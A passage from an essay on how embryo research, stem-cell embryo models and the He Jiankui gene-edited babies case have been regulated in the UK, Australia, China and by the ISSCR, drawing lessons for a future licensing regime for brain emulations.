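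The HFEA can stop work when something is badly wrong. Progress Educational Trust's *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* covers a year in which the HFEA suspended a clinic's licence in March 2024 and restored it in August. A university committee might have been able to stop its own staff from working, but it could not have stopped an outside business.

The HFEA has few options, however, between adding a condition to a licence and suspending it. Its inspectors can recommend improvements and visit more often, but it cannot fine anyone, a power it asked for in its 2023 proposals. Closing a clinic harms patients in the middle of treatment, so a regulator whose only strong sanction is closure will hesitate to use it. Stopping an emulation would usually harm nobody, and large companies might treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, so an emulation regulator would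 want the power to suspend as well as to fine.

### Why licensing embryos works

The system works partly because of the threat of prison, but much of its strength comes from the fact that human embryos are physical objects that researchers can't copy. An embryo survives outside the body for days in an incubator, or longer in a freezer. Most embryos available for research come from people who have finished IVF. Only HFEA-licensed clinics may create and store embryos for treatment, so the authority that decides who may use embryos also licenses the places they come from.

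To get embryos, a researcher without a licence would need a clinic to break the law too. The clinic would risk its own licence, and so its whole business, for a customer who may want a few dozen embryos. It could not openly charge a premium, because the Act makes it an offence for a licence holder to give or receive unauthorised payment for embryos.

The researcher could try to avoid the clinics by making embryos. Research on eggs and sperm needs no licence, but fertilising an egg does. Eggs are also hard to obtain, because collecting them requires drugs and a medical procedure, and the people equipped to do that mostly work in licensed clinics.

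Donors must currently consent to each named research project, as Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*, a legal article on the June 2026 debate, explains. An inspector can also compare the consent forms with the embryos in the freezer and ask about any that don't match. The HFEA has proposed letting donors give embryos to a research bank without choosing a project. This would be more convenient for researchers, but it would make it harder to check what each embryo may be used for unless the bank kept equally good records.

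It is hard to say how much of the good behaviour comes from the law and how much from the limited supply of embryos. Most embryologists presumably would not do secret experiments even without a law. But because embryos are scarce, the regulator has a second chance to catch someone who does. A clinic can refuse to supply them, a nurse can ask questions, or the records can show a discrepancy. A public connectome has no such checks, and the closest equivalent in emulation is the mapping stage.

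Even with embryos, statutory control covers only the licensed activity. In December 2024 Apricity, a "virtual clinic" that offered fertility services online, closed, and some patients reported losing thousands of pounds. The HFEA could not take action because Apricity had no licence and its services fell outside the Act. An emulation statute that licensed only running a model could likewise leave the regulator unable to act against related firms, such as one that rents out the processors or supplies the simulated body.

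### Quintavalle and the meaning of "embryo"

A statute has to define what it covers, and the science can change while the definition stays the same. The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". This seemed safe at the time because fertilisation was the only known way to create a human embryo.

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by cell nuclear replacement. They had taken the nucleus from an adult sheep's cell, put it into an egg emptied of its own nucleus, and made the egg develop without sperm. The same procedure with human cells would create an embryo without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion group, went to court to argue that such an embryo was outside the Act and that the HFEA had no power over it. He wanted to expose a gap in the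 law so that Parliament would have to close it.

In November 2001 the High Court agreed with him. Apparently nothing in UK law then prevented someone from cloning a human embryo and putting it in a woman. Within three weeks Parliament closed that part of the gap in the law with a short Act banning reproductive cloning. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in January 2002, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the reversal in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*.

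The judges asked what Parliament had been trying to do, and concluded that it had meant to regulate live human embryos made outside the body. The Act mentioned fertilisation because Parliament knew of no other way to make them. The judges reasoned that a cloned embryo was the same kind of thing, and that Parliament could have had no sensible reason to leave it unregulated. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, compared the Act to an old law about dogs, which a court could not apply to cats but could apply to an animal that people only later recognised as a dog.

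The ruling also had to interpret the original Act's provision that no licence could authorise replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo with a nucleus from elsewhere. This ban did not cover cloning by cell nuclear replacement, because the nucleus goes into an egg and there is no embryo until afterwards. The HFEA could therefore license cloning for research, even though Parliament had apparently tried to forbid something very similar.

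The 2008 Act redefined an embryo as a live human embryo, including an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Ministers can widen the definition by regulation if science or medicine makes it necessary, but they cannot use this power to include anything with non-human DNA. The new wording took effect in October 2009, twelve years after Dolly the sheep's cloning was announced. Embryo models, which researchers have since learned to grow, currently fall outside the Act.

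Lord Bingham's comparison is a good guide to what a court could do with an emulation statute. If a law required a licence to run "an emulation of an animal's brain", a judge could probably apply it to a model built by a method that Parliament had never heard of. The judge could not apply it to a culture of living brain cells or to an ordinary AI system, which would be like the cats in Lord Bingham's comparison, however strong the evidence that either could suffer.

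A numerical threshold in a statute is even less flexible than a verbal definition. If the law covered models with at least 90% of an animal's neurons, nobody could interpret it to include a model with 89%, and a company that wanted to avoid a licence would know exactly how many neurons to leave out. A broader definition would lead to more disputes over borderline cases, but settling those is the job of courts and regulators.

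### The 14-day limit

The 14-day limit, by contrast, is a rule that everyone understands but that has become inconvenient. It comes from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report led to the Act. The committee based the limit on the primitive streak because it marks the stage at which an embryo begins to develop as a single individual; before then, the embryo can still split into twins. At this stage the embryo has no nervous system. Expressing the limit in days made it easy to follow and check, since a laboratory only has to know the start date.

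The 14-day limit is probably the most useful idea in the Act for emulation. Regulators can enforce it without deciding when an embryo becomes a person, because Parliament chose a marker that comes well before the disputed stages and that an inspector can verify. Regulators who cannot tell when software becomes sentient could similarly cap simulated time. The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, as the 14-day limit is, and would stop some harmless research.

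For a quarter of a century the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in culture for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reached 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. The limit now prevents scientists from studying embryos in culture during the weeks that follow, when the organs begin to form and when researchers think some miscarriages and birth defects originate.

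In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to ask the government to extend the limit to 28 days. Peter Thompson, its chief executive, said in the HFEA statement that longer culture could provide valuable information for purposes already in the law, but that the decision belonged to Parliament. The HFEA inspects the laboratories, reads the protocols and knows the science, but it cannot extend the limit itself.

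The 14-day limit has lasted since 1990, and MPs would have to vote publicly to change it. ISSCR dropped its own prohibition on going past 14 days in 2021 without any such vote, so people who distrust the scientists may find Parliament's slowness reassuring. Opponents can still reasonably say that a limit does little if it moves when science catches up with it, and a first extension would make a further one easier to argue for.

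Law reform has been slow. The HFEA (2025) board papers record that its chair and chief executive were due to meet Baroness Merron, the health minister responsible for the authority, in March 2025 to discuss it. The HFEA reported in June 2026 that legislative reform "was not progressed this year". Earlier that month, the House of Lords had debated whether the law on fertility treatment was still adequate, on a motion from Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, part of an independent review of the 14-day rule, invited members of the public to consider different ways of governing embryo research. The government does not appear to have given the HFEA a public answer, and the limit is still 14 days.

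Some parts of the Act can change without a new statute, though not always quickly. The 2008 Act let ministers make an exception to the ban on altered embryos to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which passes from mother to child. Parliament approved the regulations seven years later, in 2015, and the HFEA approved three applications from patients in 2025–26. Ministers could make such a narrow exception only because Parliament had provided for it in the 2008 Act.

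An emulation statute could use the same division of labour but give the regulator more power. Parliament would keep control of the outright bans and the time limits, where delay protects against pressure from people who want them relaxed. The list of models that need a licence should be quicker to extend, because a year's delay could leave a new kind of emulation with no review at all. A regulator should be able to add to that list within weeks, with Parliament able to overrule it afterwards.

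## Embryo models: one new technology under both kinds of rule

In March 2021 a laboratory at Monash University in Australia published a method for turning adult skin cells into blastoids, embryo models that closely resemble a human embryo five to seven days old. The method needs no egg, sperm or donated embryo. Other embryo models imitate later stages. Gastruloids, for example, form the rough head-to-tail layout that appears in an embryo's third week, but lack the tissues that would become the placenta. Laboratories can grow embryo models by the thousand and alter their genes, which allows experiments that would otherwise need far more donated embryos than anyone could collect.

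The ISSCR's guidelines and the UK Act were both written to govern research on human embryos, but it was unclear whether embryo models counted as embryos. The usual markers did not help, because a model does not start with fertilisation, may begin at a stage equivalent to day five or later, and can skip steps or develop at its own pace. There is therefore no day from which to start counting towards the 14-day limit.

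The only conclusive test of whether a model could become a baby would be to put it in a womb, which the ISSCR forbids, so that question doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers have tried this with mouse, cow, pig and monkey blastoids, which developed poorly. Lewis and Holm caution against using such results to decide what to allow with human models, because implantation and early development differ between species.

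### ISSCR draws the line twice

ISSCR's 2016 guidelines referred to a structure's "organismal potential", roughly its capacity to become a whole organism. The scientists and ethicists who revised the guidelines found this hard to define. As they explain in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, they decided to sort models by how complete they were. An "integrated" model contained both the cells that form the embryo and those that form its supporting tissues, and might develop further if left in culture. Research on these models needed full committee review. A "non-integrated" model imitated only part of an embryo, and researchers only had to report the work. ISSCR did not apply the 14-day limit to either type.

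The society's board approved this scheme in December 2020, three months before the Monash paper appeared, and published it in May 2021. The scheme was partly a forecast, because most of the few models described by then were of mouse embryos. The distinction was reasonable on that evidence, because a model without a trophoblast, the outer layer of an embryo that forms much of the placenta, seemed unlikely to develop very far.

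The distinction between integrated and non-integrated models didn't hold for long. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a new ISSCR working group, describes human models that skip the blastoid stage and directly imitate an embryo during and just after implantation. These can form an organised amnion, yolk sac and primitive streak, and some lack the trophoblast. Similar mouse models have formed the beginnings of a nervous system and a heart. Even gastruloids, the standard non-integrated model, can build complex structures if researchers add the chemical signals that the missing tissues would have supplied. A team could therefore leave out one tissue, grow something more advanced than a blastoid, and only have to file a report.

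The working group deliberated for about a year and published its paper on 10 June 2025. The group recommended committee review for every organised three-dimensional model, in proportion to its complexity. Gastruloids moved from reporting to full review, while flat colonies of patterned stem cells, which researchers previously had to report, became exempt. The ISSCR adopted the changes in August and intends to use the same quick procedure for other subjects (ISSCR, 2025).

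The August update also banned ectogenesis, which here means growing an embryo model to viability outside the body. Clark and colleagues note that commercial and other groups had raised this possibility. The ban covers any purpose but applies to systems "designed" to reach viability, so a team that extended its cultures by a week at a time could say it had no such aim. Lewis and Holm would close this gap by also forbidding work meant to sustain a model's development beyond the approved period, while still allowing short studies of implantation.

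The declarations of interest show how few people are available to write rules like these. Of the working group's eleven members, one was an ISSCR officer, two had filed patent applications, and one, Patrick Tam, also sat on the Australian committee that licenses embryo research.

### The UK's voluntary code

The UK Act does not mention embryo models. In 2024, Cambridge Reproduction, a University of Cambridge research centre, and Progress Educational Trust produced a voluntary *Code of Practice* for researchers who make or use human embryo models. Its legal analysis starts from the *Quintavalle* judgment on cloned embryos. In that case, Lord Millett looked at whether an embryo could become a foetus and then a child, while his colleagues put more weight on what Parliament had meant to regulate. Current models would fail Lord Millett's test, but the answer is less certain under the other approach.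 The Code concludes that a court would probably not treat the models as embryos, so they need no HFEA licence and the 14-day limit does not apply.

If that is right, the Act does not stop anyone from placing an embryo model in a woman either. Anyone who harmed a woman this way might still face a charge of battery or a claim for negligence, but Parliament has not banned the procedure, although it banned placing cloned embryos in women in 2001.

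The UK rules that do apply depend on which cells a model is made from. A team that uses embryonic stem cells goes through the steering committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank. A team that starts from skin needs the donor's consent to create a cell line, but the law on human tissue doesn't require a licence or consent to use the line once it exists. Two laboratories could therefore grow nearly identical blastoids under different oversight. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *How can we regulate embryo model research without stifling it* adds that regulation by the HFEA, which may look like the natural choice, would overlap with the work of at least two other bodies.

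According to the University of Cambridge's *Pioneering Code of Practice released for use of stem cell-based embryo models*, this uncertainty held back research, which is presumably why scientists took the lead in writing rules for themselves. Kathy Niakan, who obtained the HFEA's genome-editing licence, was the project's principal investigator. The 13 people who drafted the Code included lawyers and ethicists, but also Naomi Moris, who had developed one of the human gastruloids. They began in March 2023, met 27 times and published in July 2024. A research council and the university paid for the project.

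The Code dropped the integrated and non-integrated labels a year before ISSCR did. It calls for a national oversight committee, with lay members, to review every project before it starts and limit culture to the shortest time needed to answer the scientific question. Researchers must also say how they will end the experiment, for example by heating the models to 56°C. A register would list projects and give the public basic details of the approved ones. Teams that had already started would not need approval.

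The drafters considered but rejected a single time limit for all models. Some members of the public they consulted worried that a model might one day feel pain. The Code's answer relies on a 2022 review by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which found that a foetus is unlikely to perceive pain before 28 weeks. No embryo model is close to that stage, so a limit based on pain would not yet restrict anything.

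The weakness is that the committee does not seem to exist. After ISSCR's 2025 update, BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* reported that the organisers were still looking for money to set up the committee and the register. Neither appears to have started work since. A British team that wants to obey the Code must therefore either wait for the committee to start work or rely on its university.

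Requests for legislation have not got far. Cambridge Reproduction's *HFEA consultation response* records that the HFEA's 2023 consultation on reforming the Act named embryo models among the new developments. That November, the HFEA asked the government to modernise the law. *UK bioethics council seeks updated regulations for embryo models* (Moran, 2024) reports that a year later the Nuffield Council called for a statutory ban, with legal penalties, on putting embryo models in a person or an animal. The Council's *NCOB SCBEM Policy Briefing* sets out three stages: establish the voluntary Code; amend the Act to ban use in pregnancy and create a "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised trial of new rules); then settle a permanent scheme. The Code's organisers replied in BioNews' *Governance and law reform proposals for stem cell based embryo models* that their own committee and register came first.

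The government has shown little interest. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked for its view on regulating embryo models through secondary legislation, a code or the HFEA. Merron (2025) replied for the health department in *Human Embryo Experiments* that it had made no formal assessment.

*Governing models of human development*, an article by the law firm Bristows, argues that people turn to legislation too quickly, and that trustworthy self-regulation may do more for public confidence in this field. That may be true of a system with a working committee, but the UK has so far relied on a document whose drafters could not find the money to put it into practice. A statutory regulator would at least have had a budget.

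### Australia's decision on blastoids

Australia's *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* defines embryos more broadly than the UK Act. It covers embryos from fertilisation and from "any other process that initiates organised development", provided the result has a human genome and the potential to form a primitive streak. Anyone who creates or uses such an embryo for research needs a licence from a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), a government agency.

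The university's ethics committee had approved the Monash laboratory's skin-cell work. On 29 June 2020, when it became clear that the cells had formed something like an embryo, the laboratory contacted the licensing committee. In July the laboratory agreed to make no more of these structures until the licensing committee had decided whether the law applied. In October the committee decided that a blastoid was a human embryo under the Act. NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023) gives this sequence, although an NHMRC guidance page dates the review to 2021–22.

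The laboratory could publish its existing work, in which it had grown no blastoid past 11 days, but it could not lawfully make more blastoids without a licence. NHMRC had no application form for embryos made without fertilisation, so it had to write one. It issued the licence on 19 October 2022, about 27 months after the laboratory had stopped. It is unclear how much of that time Monash spent on its application and how much NHMRC spent considering it. Meanwhile, teams elsewhere kept publishing on human blastoids, and Clark and colleagues cite five of their papers from 2021 and 2022.

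By the end of February 2026, Monash had made 37,017 of the 117,010 blastoids its licence allows (NHMRC, 2026). Australia's other three active licences allow at most a few hundred embryos each. Monash has to report every six months, and the committee reports to Parliament twice a year. Inspectors made one site visit and held one monitoring discussion across all four licences in the latest half-year, so they depend heavily on what licence holders tell them.

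The committee reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 about the gastruloid that Moris and her colleagues had developed. According to NHMRC, an embryo must be an "intact conceptus", with the potential to form all the parts of a normal embryo, including the placenta and amnion. The gastruloid lacked some supporting tissues, so it needed no licence. The committee said it read the law this way to let useful research proceed, and that ensuring "no prospect of sentience" was particularly important. It limited the decision to that model and to the science of the time.

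In effect, Australia now draws the line roughly where ISSCR did in 2021. A scientist in Melbourne can grow this gastruloid without a licence, but needs a committee's prior approval to comply with ISSCR's current guidelines. Australia's licensing committee could decide differently about a more advanced gastruloid, and has warned researchers to ask, but it cannot go beyond the wording of the Act.

For models that do count as embryos, the committee treats the 14-day limit as a stage of development, because models skip steps and their age in days is a poor measure of how far they have developed. Monash may grow its blastoids only until their shape or molecular features match those of an embryo at 14 days. This is stricter than anything in ISSCR's guidelines or the UK Code, neither of which sets a common endpoint for models.

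### Which regime responded faster

| | ISSCR | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear answer on human blastoids | May 2021, two months after the Monash paper | July 2024, more than three years after it, in a voluntary code | October 2020, five months before it |
| Next change | August 2025 | None yet | 2023: a decision on one gastruloid, with no change to the Act |
| Who must comply | Researchers whose university, funder or journal insists | Researchers whose university, funder or journal insists | Everyone in Australia |
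| Research known to have stopped | None | None because of the Code | Monash's blastoid work, for about 27 months |

Australia's licensing committee ruled on embryo models first, although scientific societies are usually assumed to move faster than statutes. It did not need Parliament to act because it already had a broad definition and the job of interpreting it. The usual assumption does fit the UK, which has an older statute and an experienced regulator but has not given that regulator responsibility for embryo models. Speed seems to depend more on whether someone has the power to decide borderline cases than on whether the rules are in a statute.

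ISSCR was better at correcting itself. After four years, it replaced a distinction that no longer worked, two months after its working group published the proposal. But the update is not known to have stopped any project. Only the Australian law demonstrably stopped one, and that laboratory had reported itself. It is unclear how the committee would have found a laboratory that did not.

People who think a blastoid may have the moral status of an embryo will say the Australian law worked as it should, while those who see a cluster of reprogrammed skin cells will say it delayed a leading laboratory by two years for very little benefit. I lean towards the second view in this case, but any emulation regulator would need the same power to make a well-known laboratory wait while it works out the rules.

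### What should trigger review of a brain model

An emulation rule would also have to specify which models it covers. It could define them by what they are made of, what they resemble or what they can do.

UK oversight of embryo models currently depends on what they are made from. Brain emulations are software and contain no cells, so an equivalent rule would have to refer to data, for example by covering any emulation built from a fish or mammal connectome. The rule would be easy to check if teams named their data sources, but it would also be easy to avoid, because a team could fit a network to recordings of brain activity and perhaps get similar behaviour without a connectome.

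Australia's test of what a structure could become is closer to what people worry about. But the committee could not test a blastoid's potential directly, so it checked for a full set of tissues instead. A law that required a licence for software "capable of suffering" would probably have the same problem. Reviewers have no test for suffering, so they would need to decide which software required a licence by checking it against a list of features.

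ISSCR's experience shows how a rule based on which parts a model contains can fail. The gastruloid lacked a tissue that the 2021 rule treated as decisive, but researchers added the chemical signals that tissue would have produced. A modeller could leave out whichever brain region a rule mentioned and write code to send the rest of the network the signals that region would have sent. The 2026 fly model already does something like this at the edge of the nervous system, where two fixed rules connect the network to the simulated body.

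ISSCR now asks what a model is designed to imitate. This is the best starting point for emulation because a committee can apply it to a written plan before anyone runs an emulation. A rule might cover any model meant to reproduce the organised activity of a whole vertebrate brain, or of the circuits that respond to injury. It would include the earlier zebrafish model whether it had 95% or 60% of the fish's neurons. A model of a few isolated cells would stay exempt, like a flat colony of stem cells.

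A company could avoid review by copying a mouse's brain and calling the result a robot controller. A second trigger, based on what the model does, would catch some of these cases. If a model learned to avoid a simulated injury, for instance, its owner would have to pause work and ask for review, whatever the project's stated purpose. This behaviour would not prove that the model felt anything, but a committee does not need proof to review it.

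Embryo models also show a weakness in using a time limit for emulations. The 14-day limit protects embryos because they start as a single cell and take weeks to form a nervous system. An emulation copied from an adult fish would have an adult's brain from the start, so capping simulated time would limit how long it could suffer but would not stop it before suffering becomes possible. The UK Code could omit a fixed limit because its drafters were confident that no embryo model was close to feeling pain. Nobody can be that confident about a faithful copy of a fish, so reviewers would also need to control which parts of the model researchers switch on and what they connect to it.

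## Edited embryos: what happened when a researcher ignored the guidelines

The Monash team stopped work and contacted a regulator when it was unsure of the rules. Two years earlier, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, had run an experiment that he knew the rules forbade. He used CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the husband had HIV, hoping to disable *CCR5*, a gene that makes a protein the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors then placed the embryos in the women. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that eight couples joined and one dropped out. Two of the women gave birth to three children, the first born from edited embryos.

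The medical case for the experiment was poor. The team washed the virus out of the sperm before fertilisation, which already protected the children from their fathers' infection. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a review of the case by bioethicists, reports that neither twin from the first birth has the protective mutation the researcher wanted, and that the editing also changed other parts of the twins' genomes.

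### Rules that everyone knew and nobody enforced

Scientists had already advised against such an experiment several times. The organisers of a 2015 international summit on genome editing, who included members of the American, British and Chinese academies, said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was a consensus in favour. ISSCR's 2016 guidelines prohibited the practice. In China, ethical guidelines that two ministries issued in 2003 ruled out putting a genetically modified embryo in a womb.

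But the 2003 guidelines were not legally binding. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, point out that breaching them did not lead to any specific charge or sentence. The usual penalty under rules of this kind was a warning or a notice of criticism.

The scientific advice had also become less clear. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that trials "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. The Nuffield Council published a similar report in July 2018. When Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist who had helped write the American report, asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in these documents, he replied that he had complied with all the criteria. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first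 gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation published in *Science*, describes the exchange.

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, told Cohen that the academies had contributed to the affair by not drawing a clear enough line. Charo asked in reply whether anyone could believe that a call for a moratorium would have stopped the researcher. She is probably right. Guangdong's investigators dated the start of the project to June 2016, months before the American report came out, and he was evading much plainer rules. But the criteria let him claim, and perhaps believe, that he was acting responsibly.

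### How he got past the reviewers

In March 2017 He Jiankui sought approval from the ethics committee of a private hospital, Shenzhen HarMoniCare. In the application he promised babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. It carried the signatures of seven committee members. The chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics, a sequencing company that He Jiankui had founded.

After the news broke, the hospital said that the committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected someone had forged the signatures. The court later found that the researcher had forged the ethics documents. He pleaded guilty, but the hearing was closed, and Cohen notes that the official investigators had not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot easily rule out that some members did sign. A telephone call to the hospital would have exposed a forged form, but if the form was genuine,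 the project needed a committee with no links to the applicant.

He also had to deceive the doctors. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so he had other people take the volunteers' blood tests. South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports the court's finding that doctors implanted the embryos without knowing he had edited them. In the UK, the HFEA licenses and inspects clinics, which makes them a strong control point. The Shenzhen project also needed a clinic, but its doctors relied on information the researcher had falsified.

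### Sixty people who knew

He Jiankui was less secretive with other scientists. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing before it became public. Cohen's account gives dates for some of them.

| Date | Stage of the project | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Couples enrolled | A business consultant, whom he asked to find investors for a medical tourism company |
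| January 2018 | One failed attempt to start a pregnancy | Two Stanford academics, who both objected |
| April 2018 | First pregnancy | Several people linked to Direct Genomics, including a Nobel laureate |
| October 2018 | Birth of the twins | |
| 8 November 2018 | Entry in China's clinical trial registry | Anyone who searched the registry |
| 26 November 2018 | | The public |

Matthew Porteus, one of the Stanford academics, spent at least half an hour telling the researcher why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. The Nobel laureate, Craig Mello, told the researcher he was risking the child's health and asked not to hear any more. Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, add that Mello stayed on as an adviser to the researcher's company.

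Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that scientists who had kept quiet said in their defence that they were unsure what the researcher intended. This is believable, particularly for those he misled about how far the work had gone. But some of them knew about a pregnancy, and by then there was little doubt about his intentions.

He had planned to announce the births and publish a scientific paper a month or two after a second international summit, which was due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November. The secret came out early because he had posted descriptions of the trial in the official registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found them the day before the summit, when the twins were about a month old.

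### The halt, the trial and the new crime

On 29 November, soon after the story became public, the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports. The university dismissed the researcher in January 2019, after the provincial investigation found that he had deliberately evaded supervision.

On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years and Qin Jinzhou a suspended sentence of 18 months, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The court fined both of them too.

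The three were charged under an article of the criminal law on practising medicine without a licence, and none of them was a qualified doctor. The charge fitted the case awkwardly, because a qualified fertility specialist who had done the same thing might have been much harder to convict. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, adds that Chinese law treats an offence with a sentence of three years or less as minor, whereas the maximum sentence for similar conduct was 10 years in the UK and 20 in France.

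China has since passed laws that address the subject directly. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code. That December it made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Four government bodies issued broader rules on ethical review in February 2023. In July 2024, guidelines from a new national ethics committee stated that clinical research on heritable editing was currently "irresponsible and not allowed".

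The rules on review matter more for prevention than the new criminal offence, because a prosecutor can act only after someone has implanted an embryo. But Zou and colleagues found that several agencies still shared responsibility for genome editing and none was in charge. They also cite a Chinese professor's complaint that members of hospital ethics committees often held several other posts and had no relevant training, which longer prison sentences don't fix.

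### What the guidelines achieved

The guidelines did not prevent the experiment, but they had a considerable effect afterwards. More than 100 Chinese scientists almost immediately signed a statement condemning the work, without waiting for a court to interpret the law. Chen and colleagues report that the website of the *People's Daily*, a leading official newspaper, first celebrated the experiment as a historic breakthrough but deleted the article as criticism grew. Without an agreed standard, the article might have stayed up longer.

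*The CRISPR Journal* then retracted an article in which He Jiankui and his colleagues had set out ethical principles for editing embryos. His paper on the twins was still unpublished a year later, when MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) described the ethical problem the paper posed for journals. Rice University in Texas conducted an ethics investigation of his former doctoral supervisor, Michael Deem. Williams reports in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Deem later left the university. Deem's lawyers deny a report that he regularly received data on the trial's subjects.

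These penalties are severe for anyone who wants a scientific career. He Jiankui wanted one and expected to publish, but the threat did not deter him. He seems to have thought that success would win the critics over. He was badly wrong, but the idea was not absurd, since some colleagues had already encouraged him. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and says he tried to discourage the experiment, responded to the pregnancy with an email calling it "quite an achievement".

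### Would a stricter law have stopped him?

Voluntary guidelines failed to stop the project, but the case doesn't show that a licensing law would have succeeded. China also had rules on who could receive fertility treatment, a requirement for ethical review and a criminal law that prosecutors managed to apply. None of these stopped the project either, and the conviction came 13 months after the public found out.

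A specific crime with a ten-year sentence might have frightened him more, or at least frightened his colleagues, who had less to gain. There is some evidence for this from Russia. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov has said openly that he would like to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and Zou and colleagues say he has not done so because the authorities have not approved it. This evidence is weak, because a scientist who announces his plans and asks permission is the easiest kind to stop.

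The authorities ordered a halt to the work three days after the news broke, so they evidently had the power to stop the researcher. As far as anyone can tell, they had not detected the work earlier. A report in January 2018 would have come about three months before he told colleagues about the first pregnancy. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) argues for a body that could receive such reports from any country, since so many people abroad had known.

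A report has to reach someone whose job is to investigate it and who can suspend the work in the meantime. Telling an official is not enough. Cohen says the people who knew included at least one Chinese politician, and the Harvard geneticist George Church doubts that the government was surprised at all. It would also help if witnesses had a duty to report and some protection when they did. Porteus, for example, would have needed to know where to write and what would happen next.

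Two administrative checks might have worked even if everyone had stayed silent. The clinic could have confirmed the ethics approval directly with the hospital that supposedly gave it. It could also have refused to treat anyone until the trial appeared in the public registry, which the researcher left until after the birth. Both checks require an honest clinic, but the doctors in this case seem to have been deceived rather than corrupt.

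Emulation would need the same checks earlier in a project. A pregnancy lasts months, which gives a witness time to have doubts and an authority time to respond, but a harmful emulation run could be finished overnight. Suppliers of brain data or computing time could ask the reviewing committee to confirm a project's approval before providing either. Witnesses would also need rules to compare the project with. Today, someone who sees a colleague connect an injury input to a simulated fish has no guideline for judging whether that is a breach.

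### The ten-year moratorium and the new companies

In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to have children. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies as well as researchers and patients. The call followed a meeting in Washington that March, according to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). ISCT (2025) gives three reasons: there is too little evidence that the method is safe, few patients would need it as other treatments improve, and there is no global agreement on the ethics.

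The people behind the call know the technology well, but they also have an interest in the outcome. A list of prominent participants in the March meeting, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, includes the heads of two biotechnology companies. Firms that treat living patients would suffer from another scandal over edited babies, and their products are among the alternatives to embryo editing. If they had no plans to edit embryos themselves, they were also giving up very little. These interests don't make their reasons wrong. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a newer and more precise technique, had corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others.

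BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force, although those who issued it hope that legislatures will follow it. Weeks after it appeared, about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss genetically engineering future children. One aim was to introduce investors to companies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were reported in 2025 to be considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive.

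The three organisations repeated their position that November, after further news about commercial projects, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Two of the participants repeated it again the following August in Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, not the moratorium. She then started Origin Genomics, which promises to do only research, and only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that by late September Origin's scientists were extracting stem cells from donated embryos and testing gene editors on them. One couple who donated three embryos had also invested in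 the company, the sort of conflict of interest that an ethics board should examine. Tie had been personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but she says he has no part in the company.

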